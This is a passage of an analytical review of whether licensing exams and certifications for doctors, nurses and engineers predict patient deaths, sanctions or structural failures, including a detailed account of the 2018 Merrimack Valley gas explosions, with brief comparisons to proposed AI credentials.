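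That conclusion goes further than the result. The interval for the milestone ratings runs from 5.2 per cent fewer deaths to 10.6 per cent more, so a small benefit is still possible. The timing of the ratings may also matter. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* that ratings at graduation vary less than earlier ones and tend to be lenient, perhaps because some programme directors mistake the recommended level for a requirement. Ratings that differ little between doctors are less able to predict differences in their patients' outcomes.

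Chen and colleagues used ratings that doctors received six months before graduation. They followed 1,349 doctors, mostly in family medicine, through their first year of independent practice and collected 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors with higher ratings for professionalism or communication got the top mark from more of their patients on every question, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The evidence on clinical outcomes is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one study of surgeons that found no link between milestone ratings and deaths or complications, and two others that found some link.

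Exams and supervisors probably assess different things. Exams measure knowledge, which shows up in diagnoses and deaths, while supervisors see how trainees treat people, which shows up in what patients say. The 2024 study's researchers still consider the ratings useful for running a training programme (Medical Xpress, 2024). For an employer, though, the exam scores contained useful information about patients' survival that was missing from ratings based on years of close observation.

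### Sanctions against British doctors

In Britain, researchers have linked doctors' exam results to sanctions by the medical regulator, the General Medical Council. It can strike a doctor off the register, suspend them, restrict their practice, agree undertakings with them or issue a warning. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched sanctions from 2008 to early 2017 with first-attempt results in two sets of postgraduate exams, the MRCGP for general practitioners and the MRCP(UK) for hospital physicians. Each of the five exams studied had between 17,000 and 37,000 candidates.

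Between 1.0 and 1.5 per cent of the candidates received a sanction. On every paper, the odds of a sanction fell by 44 to 50 per cent for each standard deviation of extra marks. Wakeford and colleagues summarise this as a twelvefold difference between doctors near the bottom and doctors near the top. Their published equation for the general practitioners' written paper gives the absolute risks:

| Score on the written paper | Chance of a sanction |
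|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 4.1% |
| 1 below | 2.3% |
| Average | 1.3% |
| 1 above | 0.7% |
| 2 above | 0.4% |

The exam is a poor way to identify which doctors will be sanctioned, because even among the weakest scorers, about 96 in 100 had no sanction. If one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor were picked at random, the sanctioned one would have the lower written score about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The clinical papers distinguished the two groups somewhat better than the written ones.

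The researchers found no score above which extra marks stopped helping. The odds of a sanction fell by the same proportion at every level. They argue that sanctions therefore aren't limited to a few very weak doctors, and that any lowering of the pass mark would lead to more sanctions later. The table supports this, but it also shows that a regulator gets most of the benefit near the bottom. Moving from two standard deviations below average to one below lowers sanctions by 1.8 per 100 doctors, while the same step at the top lowers them by 0.3. No exam would prevent every sanction, though. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the sanctioned doctors scored above average.

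Differences between groups of doctors could inflate the link between exam scores and sanctions. Men and doctors who qualified abroad receive more sanctions, and some of these groups also score lower on some papers. After Wakeford and colleagues adjusted for sex, ethnicity, place of qualification and time since qualifying, each additional standard deviation on the first MRCP(UK) paper was associated with 31 per cent lower odds of a sanction, down from 45 per cent but still substantial. Investigations could also inflate the link by ruining doctors' exam preparation. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because for that paper, 292 of the 424 sanctioned doctors had sat the exam at least two years before their sanction, and they did just as badly as the rest.

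A sanction also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, because it can follow a criminal conviction, dishonesty or ill health, and the register doesn't record the reason. The result may therefore reflect conscientiousness as much as medical knowledge, since careful people study harder and get into less trouble. Wakeford and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

### How the link changes with the outcome

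On a common scale, the size of the link depends heavily on what the researchers counted:

| Study | Outcome | Reduction per standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Death within 7 days of admission | About 3% |
| Norcini and colleagues | Death in hospital | About 4% |
| Gray and colleagues, 2021 | Death within 90 days of a risky clinic visit | About 18% |
| Wakeford and colleagues | Sanction by the regulator | 44–50% (odds) |

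The figures for the two studies by Gray and colleagues are conversions that assume scores follow a bell curve, and the 18 per cent could be anywhere from about 5 to 29. Even so, the results show a plausible pattern. The link is strongest for sanctions, which punish one person's conduct. It is weaker for a diagnosis that one doctor makes in a clinic, and weakest for deaths on a hospital ward, where the illness, the nurses and other doctors all affect the result. In the Pennsylvania data, Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5 per cent of the variation in deaths to the doctor and 12 per cent to the hospital. Most AI systems are more like care on a ward than a diagnosis in a clinic, because many people build and run them. An AI exam as good as ABIM's would therefore probably show a link of a few per cent, which takes a very large amount of data to detect.

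### Anaesthetists in Ethiopia

The most dramatic figure in this literature comes from its smallest study, *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality* (Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues, 2024). It covered 56 anaesthetists in 18 public hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region, all of whom had taken the national licensing exam that Ethiopia introduced in 2019 for anaesthetists and other health graduates. For one month, senior anaesthetists at each hospital checked the records of the group's patients for critical incidents, which ranged from severe changes in blood pressure (the most common) to death. About 62 per cent of patients had at least one incident, and three died.

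The headline result is an 18 per cent drop in the odds of an incident for each extra percentage point on the exam, an odds ratio of 0.82. The anaesthetists' scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so the odds ratio per standard deviation is about 0.19 (0.82 to the power of 8.5). That would make this multiple-choice exam one of the best predictors of human performance ever found. On average, 62 per cent of patients had an incident. At that rate, an anaesthetist one standard deviation below the mean would have incidents with 90 per cent of patients, compared with 23 per cent for one who scored a standard deviation above it.

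Asemu and colleagues noticed that their figure of 18 per cent was far larger than the 0.2 per cent per point in Norcini and colleagues' study. They suggest the difference arises because they counted mild incidents as well as deaths. That might explain a link a few times stronger, but not a difference this large.

A mix-up over units is more likely. The methods section describes converting the scores into standard deviations before the analysis, but later defines the score as the percentage of correct answers, and the results are given per percentage point. The confidence interval suggests that the results are actually per standard deviation. With 911 patients and scores spread this widely, an ordinary regression would give an interval of about 0.81 to 0.83 for the odds ratio per percentage point. The published interval, 0.70 to 0.96, is about ten times as wide and close to what the same calculation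 gives per standard deviation. The intervals for the study's other two outcomes also fit this explanation.

If so, the odds of an incident fell by 18 per cent for each standard deviation increase in exam score. An anaesthetist who scored one standard deviation below the mean would have incidents with about 67 per cent of patients, compared with about 58 per cent for one who scored one standard deviation above it. Those rates are believable for an outcome that includes a drop in blood pressure.

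The result would still be fragile, because patients of the same anaesthetist tend to have similar outcomes. The 911 patients of 56 anaesthetists therefore provide less information than 911 unrelated patients would, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. If anaesthetists accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in incidents, as Abulela and colleagues found doctors did for deaths, the interval would widen enough to include no effect.

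Another of the paper's figures points against its headline result. Asemu and colleagues tested how well a cut-off score of 50 per cent separated patients who had an incident from those who did not. The anaesthetist had scored above 50 per cent for 90 per cent of the patients who had an incident and 82 per cent of those who did not. In this raw comparison, patients of the lowest scorers did slightly better. Adjusting for sicker patients or harder operations can reverse a raw difference, but an effect as large as an odds ratio of 0.19 should be visible here.

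The other two outcomes had no clear link with exam scores once the analysis allowed for other factors. One was the share of standards for safe anaesthesia that each patient's care met, which averaged 69 per cent. The other was how satisfied 400 patients said they were. Poor record-keeping may be partly to blame for the lack of a clear link, since a standard counted as unmet if nobody recorded it.

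Recent on-the-job training was more clearly linked to all three outcomes than the exam was. Anaesthetists who had received such training in the past year had about a third of the odds of an incident that the others had. But only 14 of the 56 had received it, and hospitals may have chosen their best people for it.

### Who ran the studies

Much of this evidence comes from the organisations that sell or run the assessments. Gray, a researcher at ABIM, led the 2021 and 2024 studies and is the corresponding author of the 2025 one. Lipner, a co-author of the first two, also works for an exam body. Abulela and colleagues worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the data from the American licensing exam. Landon, who worked on several of the ABIM studies, is at Harvard Medical School. Nobody on Wakeford's team lists a royal college as an employer, and nobody on the Ethiopian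 team lists the health ministry.

The exam bodies' involvement in this research is hard to avoid, because they hold the scores. The effects they report are small and come with intervals, which suggests they did not invent the evidence. Their publicity is less careful. In its announcement of the 2024 study, ABIM tells readers that they can "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, and Landon says in it that the knowledge "directly translates into improved outcomes". A study of this design can't establish either claim.

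The dispute over supervisors' ratings shows why it matters who owns a measure. ABIM's researchers found that their exam predicted patient outcomes and that the milestones did not. Chen and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the accreditation council that runs the milestones, found that the milestones predicted patients' opinions of their doctors. Both findings may well be right, since they concern different outcomes, but each team chose an outcome that its employer's measure predicted.

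## Do certified nurses make fewer errors?

Hospitals with more specialty-certified nurses tend to have slightly lower death rates, but researchers haven't established that the certified nurses are the reason. They know even less about the exam American nurses must take before they can practise.

That exam, the NCLEX, has one version for registered nurses and another for licensed practical nurses, who train for less time and have more limited duties. Specialty certification comes later and is voluntary. An intensive care nurse, for example, can earn the CCRN credential by passing a critical care exam. Because specialty certification is voluntary, researchers can compare certified nurses with uncertified colleagues on the same ward, which they can't do with a compulsory exam like the NCLEX.

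### The missing study of the licensing exam

No published study appears to link NCLEX results to errors, discipline or harm to patients. Researchers have mostly tried to predict who will pass. *Predictors of NCLEX-RN success in a baccalaureate nursing program* (2003), for instance, compared how well two commercial tests predicted which of 224 final-year students would pass. Elsevier, which sells one of those tests, has run similar research. These studies treat passing as the final outcome, so they can't show whether it predicts safer care.

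The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) is well placed to fill this gap because it runs the exam and keeps Nursys, a national database of nursing licences and disciplinary actions. Schwartz (2023), NCSBN's director of outreach, explains in *Next Generation NCLEX* that the exam's software estimates each candidate's ability as the answers come in. The council could match those estimates to later discipline, much as Wakeford and colleagues did for British doctors. It could also compare nurses who passed on the first attempt with those who needed several, since both groups go on to practise.

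Between 2010 and 2015, a large medical centre in the American Midwest assessed more than 5,000 newly graduated nurses after hiring them and before they started work. *A Crisis in Competency* reports that only 23 per cent showed the competence expected of a beginner. Most of the nurses must have passed the NCLEX or been about to, because they needed a licence to do the job. Either many people pass the NCLEX before they are ready, or the employer's assessment sets a higher standard than a beginner needs to meet. Data on harm to these nurses' patients could show which is true, but the assessment measured only competence.

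### Where the 65 and 50 per cent come from

In 2023 NCSBN redesigned the NCLEX to test clinical judgment more thoroughly, partly through case studies that continue across several questions. To support the change, Schwartz's slides cite three figures from a 2012 literature review: poor clinical decisions account for 65 per cent of errors, 50 per cent of novice nurses are involved in errors, and 20 per cent of employers are satisfied with novices' decision-making.

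NCSBN partly funded that review, Muntean's *Nursing clinical decision-making* (2012). Muntean writes that up to 65 per cent of the adverse events suffered by hospital patients may be preventable, and attributes these events to poor clinical decision-making. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by illness, while an error is a mistake that may or may not injure anyone. Muntean's main reference is a 2004 reprint of a 1991 Harvard study of injuries from all hospital care, including surgery. The original claim was therefore about injuries to all hospital patients, whoever was responsible, and Muntean qualified it with "up to" and "may be". The slides, which were about nurses, dropped both qualifiers and changed the claim to one about errors.

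The link to decision-making is weak too, because many preventable injuries don't come from a bad decision. A nurse may give the wrong drug because two packages look alike, or a patient may catch an infection because the ward is short of clean equipment. Muntean cites better evidence that judgment matters. In one study, 60 per cent of cardiac arrests among hospital patients were preventable, and in nearly half of those cases staff had recorded signs of deterioration in the previous 24 hours without acting on them. This shows that staff miss warnings, but not how often a new nurse was at fault.

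The 50 per cent figure is easier to trace. Muntean cites three sources for it, including a survey by NCSBN itself, described in *Report of Findings from the Practice and Professional Issues Survey Fall 2004* (Kenward and Zhong, 2006). Kenward and Zhong sent questionnaires to 1,000 registered nurses and 1,000 practical nurses who had recently passed the NCLEX, and 63 per cent of the registered nurses and 52 per cent of the practical nurses replied. Among those who replied, 53.5 per cent of the registered nurses and 47.5 per cent of the practical nurses reported having been involved in an error.

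The survey counted nurses as "involved" in an error if they made it, supervised the person who made it, or discovered that somebody else had made it. The error didn't need to have hurt anyone, as long as it could have. A new nurse who noticed a colleague's mistake and stopped it would therefore count towards the 50 per cent, although hospitals want new nurses to do this. Self-reports are also hard to interpret. Only 24 per cent of practical nurses whose first language wasn't English reported involvement in an error, against 50 per cent of native speakers. The non-native speakers may have been more careful, but they may also have been less willing to admit errors on a form.

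One result in the survey supports NCSBN's interest in judgment. Among registered nurses who felt their classes had definitely prepared them to make decisions using data from several sources, 52 per cent had been involved in an error, compared with 73 per cent of those who felt unprepared. However, only 40 nurses felt unprepared, and a nurse who has just made a mistake may judge their training more harshly. When Kenward and Zhong asked what contributed to errors, 55 per cent of registered nurses named inadequate staffing and 43 per cent named poor communication. An exam for individual nurses can't do much about either, but employers may be able to do more. NCSBN's *Transition to Practice Study in Hospital Settings* (2015) found that new nurses in established support programmes reported fewer errors, though these were also self-reported.

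Everyone in the 2004 survey had passed the NCLEX, so the 50 per cent figure suggests that passing the old exam didn't prevent errors. That is a fair argument for changing the exam, but it isn't evidence that the new one will prevent more errors or that nurses with higher scores make fewer.

Muntean's review is more cautious than the slides that cite it. Most of the roughly 200 articles it covers in detail were exploratory, and few were experiments. Many relied on interviews or observation, and nearly all didn't show that two researchers would sort the same material the same way. In one of the better studies, nurses decided whether patients in written cases needed intervention. Experienced nurses were more accurate than novices when they had plenty of time, but not when they were rushed. Nurses who show good judgment in a quiet exam room may likewise not show it on a busy night shift. The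 review reasonably supports the claim that new nurses find complex decisions hard, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

The figures have nevertheless spread. At least one later nursing publication combines them into a claim found in neither original source, that 50 to 65 per cent of new nurses are involved in errors related to poor clinical decisions.

### Why discipline is a weak measure of safety

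If NCSBN matched exam results to its own database, the outcome it measured would be discipline by a state nursing board, which can range from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. In *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License*, Zhong, Martin and Alexander (2022), who work at NCSBN, found that boards disciplined 11,397 of about 4.8 million nurses in 2019, or 0.24 per cent.

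Nurses make far more errors than boards discipline them for. In another study, 393 full-time hospital nurses kept a daily log for 28 days, and 30 per cent of them recorded at least one error. They recorded 199 errors in all, a rate of more than six per nurse per year. At that rate, 1,000 hospital nurses would make over 6,000 errors a year, and boards would discipline two or three of the nurses. Many of the logged errors were harmless, so we wouldn't expect the numbers to match, but disciplinary records cover so few cases that they depend heavily on which errors come to light. In a survey about medication errors, 36 per cent of nurses admitted not reporting at least one because doing so might damage them.

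Most disciplinary cases also aren't clearly about the quality of care. Zhong and colleagues list the violations behind the discipline in states outside the Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement that lets nurses work in all member states on one licence:

| Violation, states outside the compact, 2019 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | 913 | 10.9% |
| Unable to practise safely because of alcohol or drugs | 484 | 5.8% |
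| Breaking laws, regulations or rules | 387 | 4.6% |
| Substandard or inadequate care | 333 | 4.0% |
| Inadequate records | 221 | 2.6% |
| False reports or records | 205 | 2.5% |
| Other | 5,801 | 69.5% |

Boards recorded only about 15 violations for substandard care per 100,000 nurses, though the large "other" group may include some failures of care. At that rate, a study that followed 100,000 new nurses for a year would find too few cases to show much about whether exam scores predict substandard care. Counting all discipline would give the researchers more cases, but they would then mostly be testing whether the exam predicts things like convictions and addiction.

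Differences in discipline rates can reflect who is eligible for a licence, as the Nurse Licensure Compact shows. Nurses with a multistate licence had a discipline rate of 0.11 per cent, against 0.23 per cent for nurses in states outside the compact and 0.40 per cent for nurses in compact states who held only a single-state licence. Zhong and colleagues conclude that multistate licence holders "maintain and augment patient safety". But all three groups take the same licensing exam, and applicants for a multistate licence must also pass a criminal background check. A conviction or a disciplinary record can rule them out, which would naturally lower the group's discipline rate.

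Boards recorded violations for substandard care at about the same rate in both groups, roughly 15 per 100,000 nurses (222 among 1,468,682 multistate nurses and 333 among 2,173,840 nurses outside the compact). The lower overall discipline rate of multistate nurses therefore comes from other categories, especially criminal convictions, where their rate was less than a quarter of the other group's. If an AI credential required a clean record, its holders could likewise break fewer rules without building safer systems.

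An employer may learn more from a nurse's past jobs. Employers had previously disciplined or dismissed 60 per cent of the 725 nurses with complete job histories in research listed in NCSBN's *Resource Center*. The council suggests that job history could help identify the small group of nurses at risk of serious lapses in practice. Its usefulness would depend on how many nurses without such lapses have similar histories.

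### Hospitals with more certified nurses

The best-known study of specialty certification and patient outcomes, by Kendall-Gallagher and colleagues (2011), covered about 1.3 million surgical patients in 652 American hospitals. It compared each hospital's share of certified nurses with its rates of death within 30 days and of "failure to rescue", meaning death after a complication. The study adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

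Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with both a bachelor's degree and a certification was linked to 2 per cent lower odds of patient death within 30 days and of failure to rescue. The same increase in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was linked to 6 per cent lower odds of each outcome. Certification without a degree was not linked to either.

If 2 per cent of patients die, 2 per cent lower odds means about 4 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. That could still matter across a million operations, but a difference this small could easily come from something else about the hospitals. The role of the degree is also hard to interpret. Nurses may need a broader education to use specialist knowledge, or hospitals that attract many nurses with both qualifications may have fewer deaths because they are better run and better funded. In a 2009 survey of hospital nurses,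 certified nurses had more years of experience and were more likely to work in academic medical centres and in hospitals with an award for strong nursing.

Later research didn't settle the matter. A 2019 systematic review of 41 studies of specialty certification grouped their results into 27 findings about patients, 54 about nurses (such as their confidence and job satisfaction) and 6 about organisations. The reviewers warned that specialty certifications and the bodies that sell them could keep multiplying without anyone questioning the assumptions behind them.

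Some of those bodies also take part in the research. Infection Control Today's *Study Finds Certification May Impact Surgical Patients* describes a study of 447 nursing units, which found better outcomes in surgical intensive care where more nurses held certain surgical certifications. One co-author, who was director of credentialing at CCI, which certifies operating room nurses, said that higher certification rates "contributed to" the better outcomes. The study compared units at a single point in time, so it can show that certification and better outcomes are correlated, but not that certification contributed to them.

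### The ecological fallacy

Studies of hospital averages have a further problem, which is that they never observe whether certified nurses' own patients do better. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them. Suppose that two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, and that each patient has one nurse:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
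|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a certified nurse | 600, of whom 12 die (2%) | 200, of whom 8 die (4%) | 800, of whom 20 die (2.5%) |
| Patients with an uncertified nurse | 400, of whom 8 die (2%) | 800, of whom 32 die (4%) | 1,200, of whom 40 die (3.3%) |
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 20 die (2%) | 1,000, of whom 40 die (4%) | 2,000, of whom 60 die (3%) |

Suppose Hospital A has three times Hospital B's share of certified nurses and half its death rate, but within each hospital, patients are equally likely to die whether or not their nurse is certified. A study comparing hospital averages would make certification look very effective, even though Hospital A might have fewer deaths because it has more staff or better surgeons. In that case, having every nurse in Hospital B take the exam would not lower its death rate.

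Besides matching patients to nurses, researchers have to compare patients within the same hospital, as Gray and colleagues did for doctors. In the last column, which pools the two hospitals' patients, those with certified nurses still seem to do better, 2.5 per cent against 3.3, because most of them were in the better hospital.

Group averages can still capture a benefit that a comparison of individual nurses would miss. If certified nurses teach their colleagues, a ward with several of them may become safer for everyone, including the patients of uncertified nurses. But we can't use hospital averages to distinguish this effect from the example above.

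### One head nurse in Tokyo

*Impact of having a certified nurse specialist in critical care nursing* (Fukuda, Sakurai and Kashiwagi, 2020) avoids comparing different hospitals by following one ten-bed intensive care unit in Tokyo over time. In April 2017 the unit got a head nurse with Japan's certified nurse specialist qualification, which requires a master's degree. In the three years before, 6.5 per cent of 1,988 patients died in the unit, compared with 4.2 per cent of 1,664 in the two years after. After adjustment, the odds of death were 48 per cent lower, with an interval from 27 to 64 per cent.

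This would be a large effect for one appointment, and other changes may explain some of it. Intensive care specialists took over running the unit in the same month, and Fukuda and colleagues cite earlier research linking such doctors to lower mortality. The hospital also opened a separate emergency intensive care unit, which took many of the most urgent cases. Emergency admissions fell from 53 to 31 per cent of the original unit's total, while planned surgery increased.

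The statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this, partly because one of the hospital's two severity scores counts the equipment and treatment a patient receives. A unit that uses more devices will therefore seem to have sicker patients. The score also counts being on a ventilator, which affects the study's other main result, an 80 per cent fall in the odds of a patient being on one after adjustment. Before adjustment, the share of patients on ventilators fell from 38 to 33 per cent, a drop of only about 19 per cent in the odds. The rest of the apparent effect comes from an adjustment that partly uses ventilation to predict ventilation.

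Even with perfect adjustment, the study would cover only one head nurse, whose successes might be due to the certification, the master's degree, earlier experience or personality. Fukuda and colleagues rightly say they can't conclude that the appointment directly affected patients.

### Matching patients to their nurses in South Carolina

A study published in June 2026 in *Nursing Outlook* deals with the ecological problem more directly. According to AONL's *Specialty nurse certification linked to better patient outcomes* (2026), a summary by an association of nurse leaders, the researchers used electronic health records from four South Carolina hospitals to link 42,078 patients to the 2,683 nurses who cared for them. Patients who received a higher proportion of their care from specialty-certified nurses had lower odds of dying in hospital, of developing pressure ulcers, and of getting bacteria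 in the urine or blood from a catheter. The summary doesn't give the size of these differences, so it can't show how many patients might benefit.

The method is uncommon in research on nurses. *The Effect of Nurse Graduateness on Patient Mortality* used it to study nurses with degrees, and noted that all but three earlier studies had combined hospital death rates with surveys of nurses, often from different times. The South Carolina records show which nurses cared for each patient, so they can capture differences in exposure to certified nurses between patients on the same ward. The outcomes studied there also depend more on nursing than most deaths do, because nurses turn patients to prevent pressure ulcers and look after their catheters.

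Certified nurses tend to be more experienced, which could explain any difference in error rates. Critical care is the most common specialty certification, and intensive care patients are more likely to die, which could hide a real benefit of certification unless the researchers compared patients on similar wards. Shift leaders may also give the most difficult patients to the most capable nurses, which could hide a benefit too.

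Timing can also bias the results. If a patient gets an infection on an ordinary ward and then moves to intensive care, much of their care from certified nurses comes after the infection. A sound analysis would count only the care before it. As with the Ethiopian anaesthetists, the number of patients makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the patients came from only four hospitals in one state.

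Comparing shifts on the same unit can reduce some of these problems. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011) used this method to test the effect of staffing levels within a single institution. A similar study of certification could compare nights when a ward has four certified nurses on duty with nights when it has one. This would remove differences between hospitals, and the comparison would be closer to random if managers don't schedule nurses around particular patients. It could show whether patients are safer when certified nurses are on duty, but separating the effect of the exam from the kind of nurse who takes it would require data from before and after each nurse certified.

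## Does licensing engineers prevent failures?

Licensing engineers may prevent some failures, but no published study seems to link engineers' exam scores or licence status to how often their bridges, buildings or pipelines fail. The most detailed evidence comes from the investigation of one gas disaster in Massachusetts. The closest statistics are on related subjects, such as injuries to electricians.

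### The licence and the seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers, but the requirements are similar. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes the usual steps in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). A candidate earns a four-year engineering degree, passes the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, works for four years under a licensed professional engineer (PE), and passes the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) develops and scores both exams.

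On projects such as roads, bridges and dams, a professional engineer (PE) must approve the drawings and stamp them with a personal seal, which makes the PE personally accountable for them. The PE must have been in "responsible charge", which means they made the engineering decisions or directed the people who did. PEs also follow a code of ethics that puts public safety first and limits them to work they are competent to do.

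A bridge can't go ahead until a PE seals the plans, but no AI system needs approval from someone with an AIGP. The seal also makes it hard to isolate the exams' effect. If licensed engineers had fewer failures, the reason could be the degree, the years of supervised work, the fear of losing the licence or the power to withhold a seal.

Most American engineers never need a licence. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that 31 per cent of civil engineers held one in 2012, but only 9 per cent of electrical engineers and 9 per cent of industrial engineers. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, in response to water speculators who called themselves engineers. Employers mostly opposed strict rules, and accepted licensing on condition that they could still use unlicensed engineers for most tasks.

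Many states exempt whole industries from engineering licensing requirements. The NTSB counted 34 states in which utilities could do engineering work affecting public safety without a licensed professional engineer's seal. Hamilton (2019) reports in *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption*, written for the National Society of Professional Engineers, that 53 states and territories allow some exemption but only 16 have one for public utilities. Both counts drew on the work of engineering bodies, so the gap probably reflects different definitions or an error in one count.

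### Why nobody has the numbers

Researchers could compare accident rates in states with and without these exemptions. They could also compare states with high and low pass rates. Hur and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of candidates passed in California in a typical year, against well over 80 per cent in Idaho. But a comparison of failures in those two states would also have to allow for earthquakes, the age of the buildings and the kind of work engineers do there.

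Structures fail far less often than patients die in hospital. They sometimes fail decades after they were designed, and dozens of people may have contributed to the fault. Engineering also has no equivalent of the Medicare records that let researchers match a doctor to each patient. In the 2022 forum discussion *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, the licensed engineer Mitchell Winkler said it would be interesting to see the data on injuries, deaths and financial losses across industries exempt from licensing.

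Without such data, both sides argue from principle or from disasters. NCEES's *Why Licensure Matters* tells the public that licensing "provides public protection" through education, experience and exams. *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, an article in the engineering magazine Machine Design, blames exemptions for a culture that led to failures including the Ford Pinto's dangerous fuel tank and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

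The examples fit the argument poorly if licences are supposed to prevent failures by ensuring that engineers know enough. By the magazine's account, the Pinto's engineers knew about the explosion risk and how to remove it for $11 a car, and an engineer warned managers to delay Challenger's launch. Those engineers lacked the power to stop the project, or a strong enough reason to use it. A licence might have supplied that through the seal or the code of ethics, but a harder exam would not have. A list of disasters also leaves out the exempt projects that went well and the failures that licensed engineers approved, so it can't show which group does better.

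### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, gas from Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, entered homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts, at far too high a pressure. The resulting fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old man, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

The local network ran at low pressure, so most of its safety depended on 14 stations where gas came in from high-pressure pipes. Each station used two pressure regulators (automatic valves) in a row, the second as a backup, to cut the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main beyond it. If the pressure in that main fell, the regulator opened to let in more gas.

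Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the old main. When a crew half a mile away disconnected that main, the pressure in it dropped, and both regulators responded by opening fully, although the new main was supplying the homes. A single action defeated the main safeguard and its backup together, which is a common-cause failure.

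### The missing sensing lines

The job instructions did not include moving the sensing lines. The crew followed the instructions exactly, and every member held the qualifications that federal pipeline rules require. The NTSB ruled out the crew's training as a factor.

The field engineer who prepared the plans had a mechanical engineering degree and about a year's experience when he got the project in 2015. He had qualified as an engineer-in-training but hadn't worked long enough to take the second exam. He relied mainly on the company's digital maps. Neither the maps nor the station drawings showed the sensing lines. The company's local operations centre had the information on paper, but the NTSB found that it wasn't easy to access.

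NiSource had taught the engineer about regulators and sensing lines. His training included a 2015 notice warning that a regulator cut off from its sensing line could cause a "catastrophic event", but the notice was about digging within 25 feet of a station, and this job was more than 2,000 feet away. Even with that training, he had limited knowledge of the lines' importance, according to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), an urgent report issued two months after the accident. He may well have been able to answer an exam question about a broken sensing line without seeing that his own project would have the same effect as a break.

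Other people knew the lines would eventually have to move. In October 2016 the local construction leader mentioned it in an email to the department that maintained the regulators, but nobody added the step to the plans. The employee who received the email later left the company. The city then suspended the work for more than a year, and according to NiSource, nearly all the project staff changed in that time.

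### Who approved the plans

Two licensed PEs, the field engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, signed off on the project. Neither stamped the drawings, because Massachusetts exempted utilities and the company didn't require it. Neither was in responsible charge, and both told investigators that they had not checked every step. The project needed the director's approval because it cost more than $1 million, and the director reviewed it at a high level.

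The company also held reviews where engineers and construction staff were supposed to catch errors. The department that maintained the regulators took part in none of them, because the rules made its participation optional and the field engineer didn't think the work affected that department. The only record of the last review, in December 2017, is a new set of signatures on the previous review's paperwork.

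Supporters of licensing can fairly say that this did not test the licence, since the licensed engineers had no duty to approve the plans as PEs. A PE who has to seal a drawing, and may lose a career over it, has more reason to ask where the sensing lines are. But a seal could fail as the December 2017 signatures did. If a busy company asks one PE to seal hundreds of routine jobs, sealing them can become as much of a formality as signing them. The PE would also have had the same incomplete maps.

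### What the investigators concluded

In its 2018 report, the NTSB said that a review by all departments, together with a professional engineer's seal, "would likely have identified the omission" of the sensing lines from the plans. The review alone might have been enough, because the technicians who maintained the lines were the people most likely to notice they were missing, and they didn't need an engineering licence to do so.

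The NTSB asked Massachusetts to end its exemption, and the governor signed a law doing so on 31 December 2018, less than two months later. The NTSB also asked NiSource to have every relevant department review its plans and a professional engineer seal them. It asked the company to complete its records, assess the risks of each change, and monitor gas pressure during such work with staff ready to shut the system down.

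The full report the following year gave licensing a smaller role. NTSB found that the probable cause was weak engineering management, and that the low-pressure network's inadequate protection against excess pressure contributed. Neither finding mentions a missing licence or seal. On licensing, NTSB concluded only that a seal would show that an accredited professional with the right skills had approved the plans. It still recommended that all 34 exempt states end the exemption for gas projects.

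In letters that October to the federal pipeline regulator and state governors, NTSB (2019) listed eight safety issues from the accident: licensed approval, gas regulations, project documentation, plan reviews, project management, risk assessment, safety management systems and emergency response. (The letters put the number of exempt states at 31, which NTSB corrected in 2021.) The investigation makes it plausible that a licensed engineer with full responsibility could have prevented the accident. It can't show how much licensing matters compared with the other seven issues, because all eight were present in the same accident. NTSB also didn't compare gas accidents in states that required a seal with those in states that didn't.

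Similar accidents before this one point to a different remedy. NTSB had investigated seven such accidents since 1969, in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network. The 1977 accident in El Paso was nearly identical, with a crew isolating an old main that still had the sensing lines attached. NTSB therefore also asked the federal regulator to require protection that no single mistake or broken part could defeat. A network with a pressure regulator at every house, which Columbia Gas installed afterwards, is safer even when an engineer overlooks something.

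NiSource's later safety record will be weak evidence about the effect of licensing. The company began requiring engineers' seals on complex projects in January 2019, but it also introduced wider reviews, mapped its sensing lines and started installing automatic pressure controls. Any of these changes could explain a fall in accidents.

APGA, the association of publicly owned gas utilities, commented on the Massachusetts rules for the new law. It agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve drawings that affect safety, but objected to making a PE licence the only way to verify that knowledge (APGA, 2019). This objection is reasonable, since the technicians knew more about these sensing lines than the PEs did. But a company that relies on other evidence of skill still has to name someone responsible for the whole plan, and Columbia Gas hadn't.

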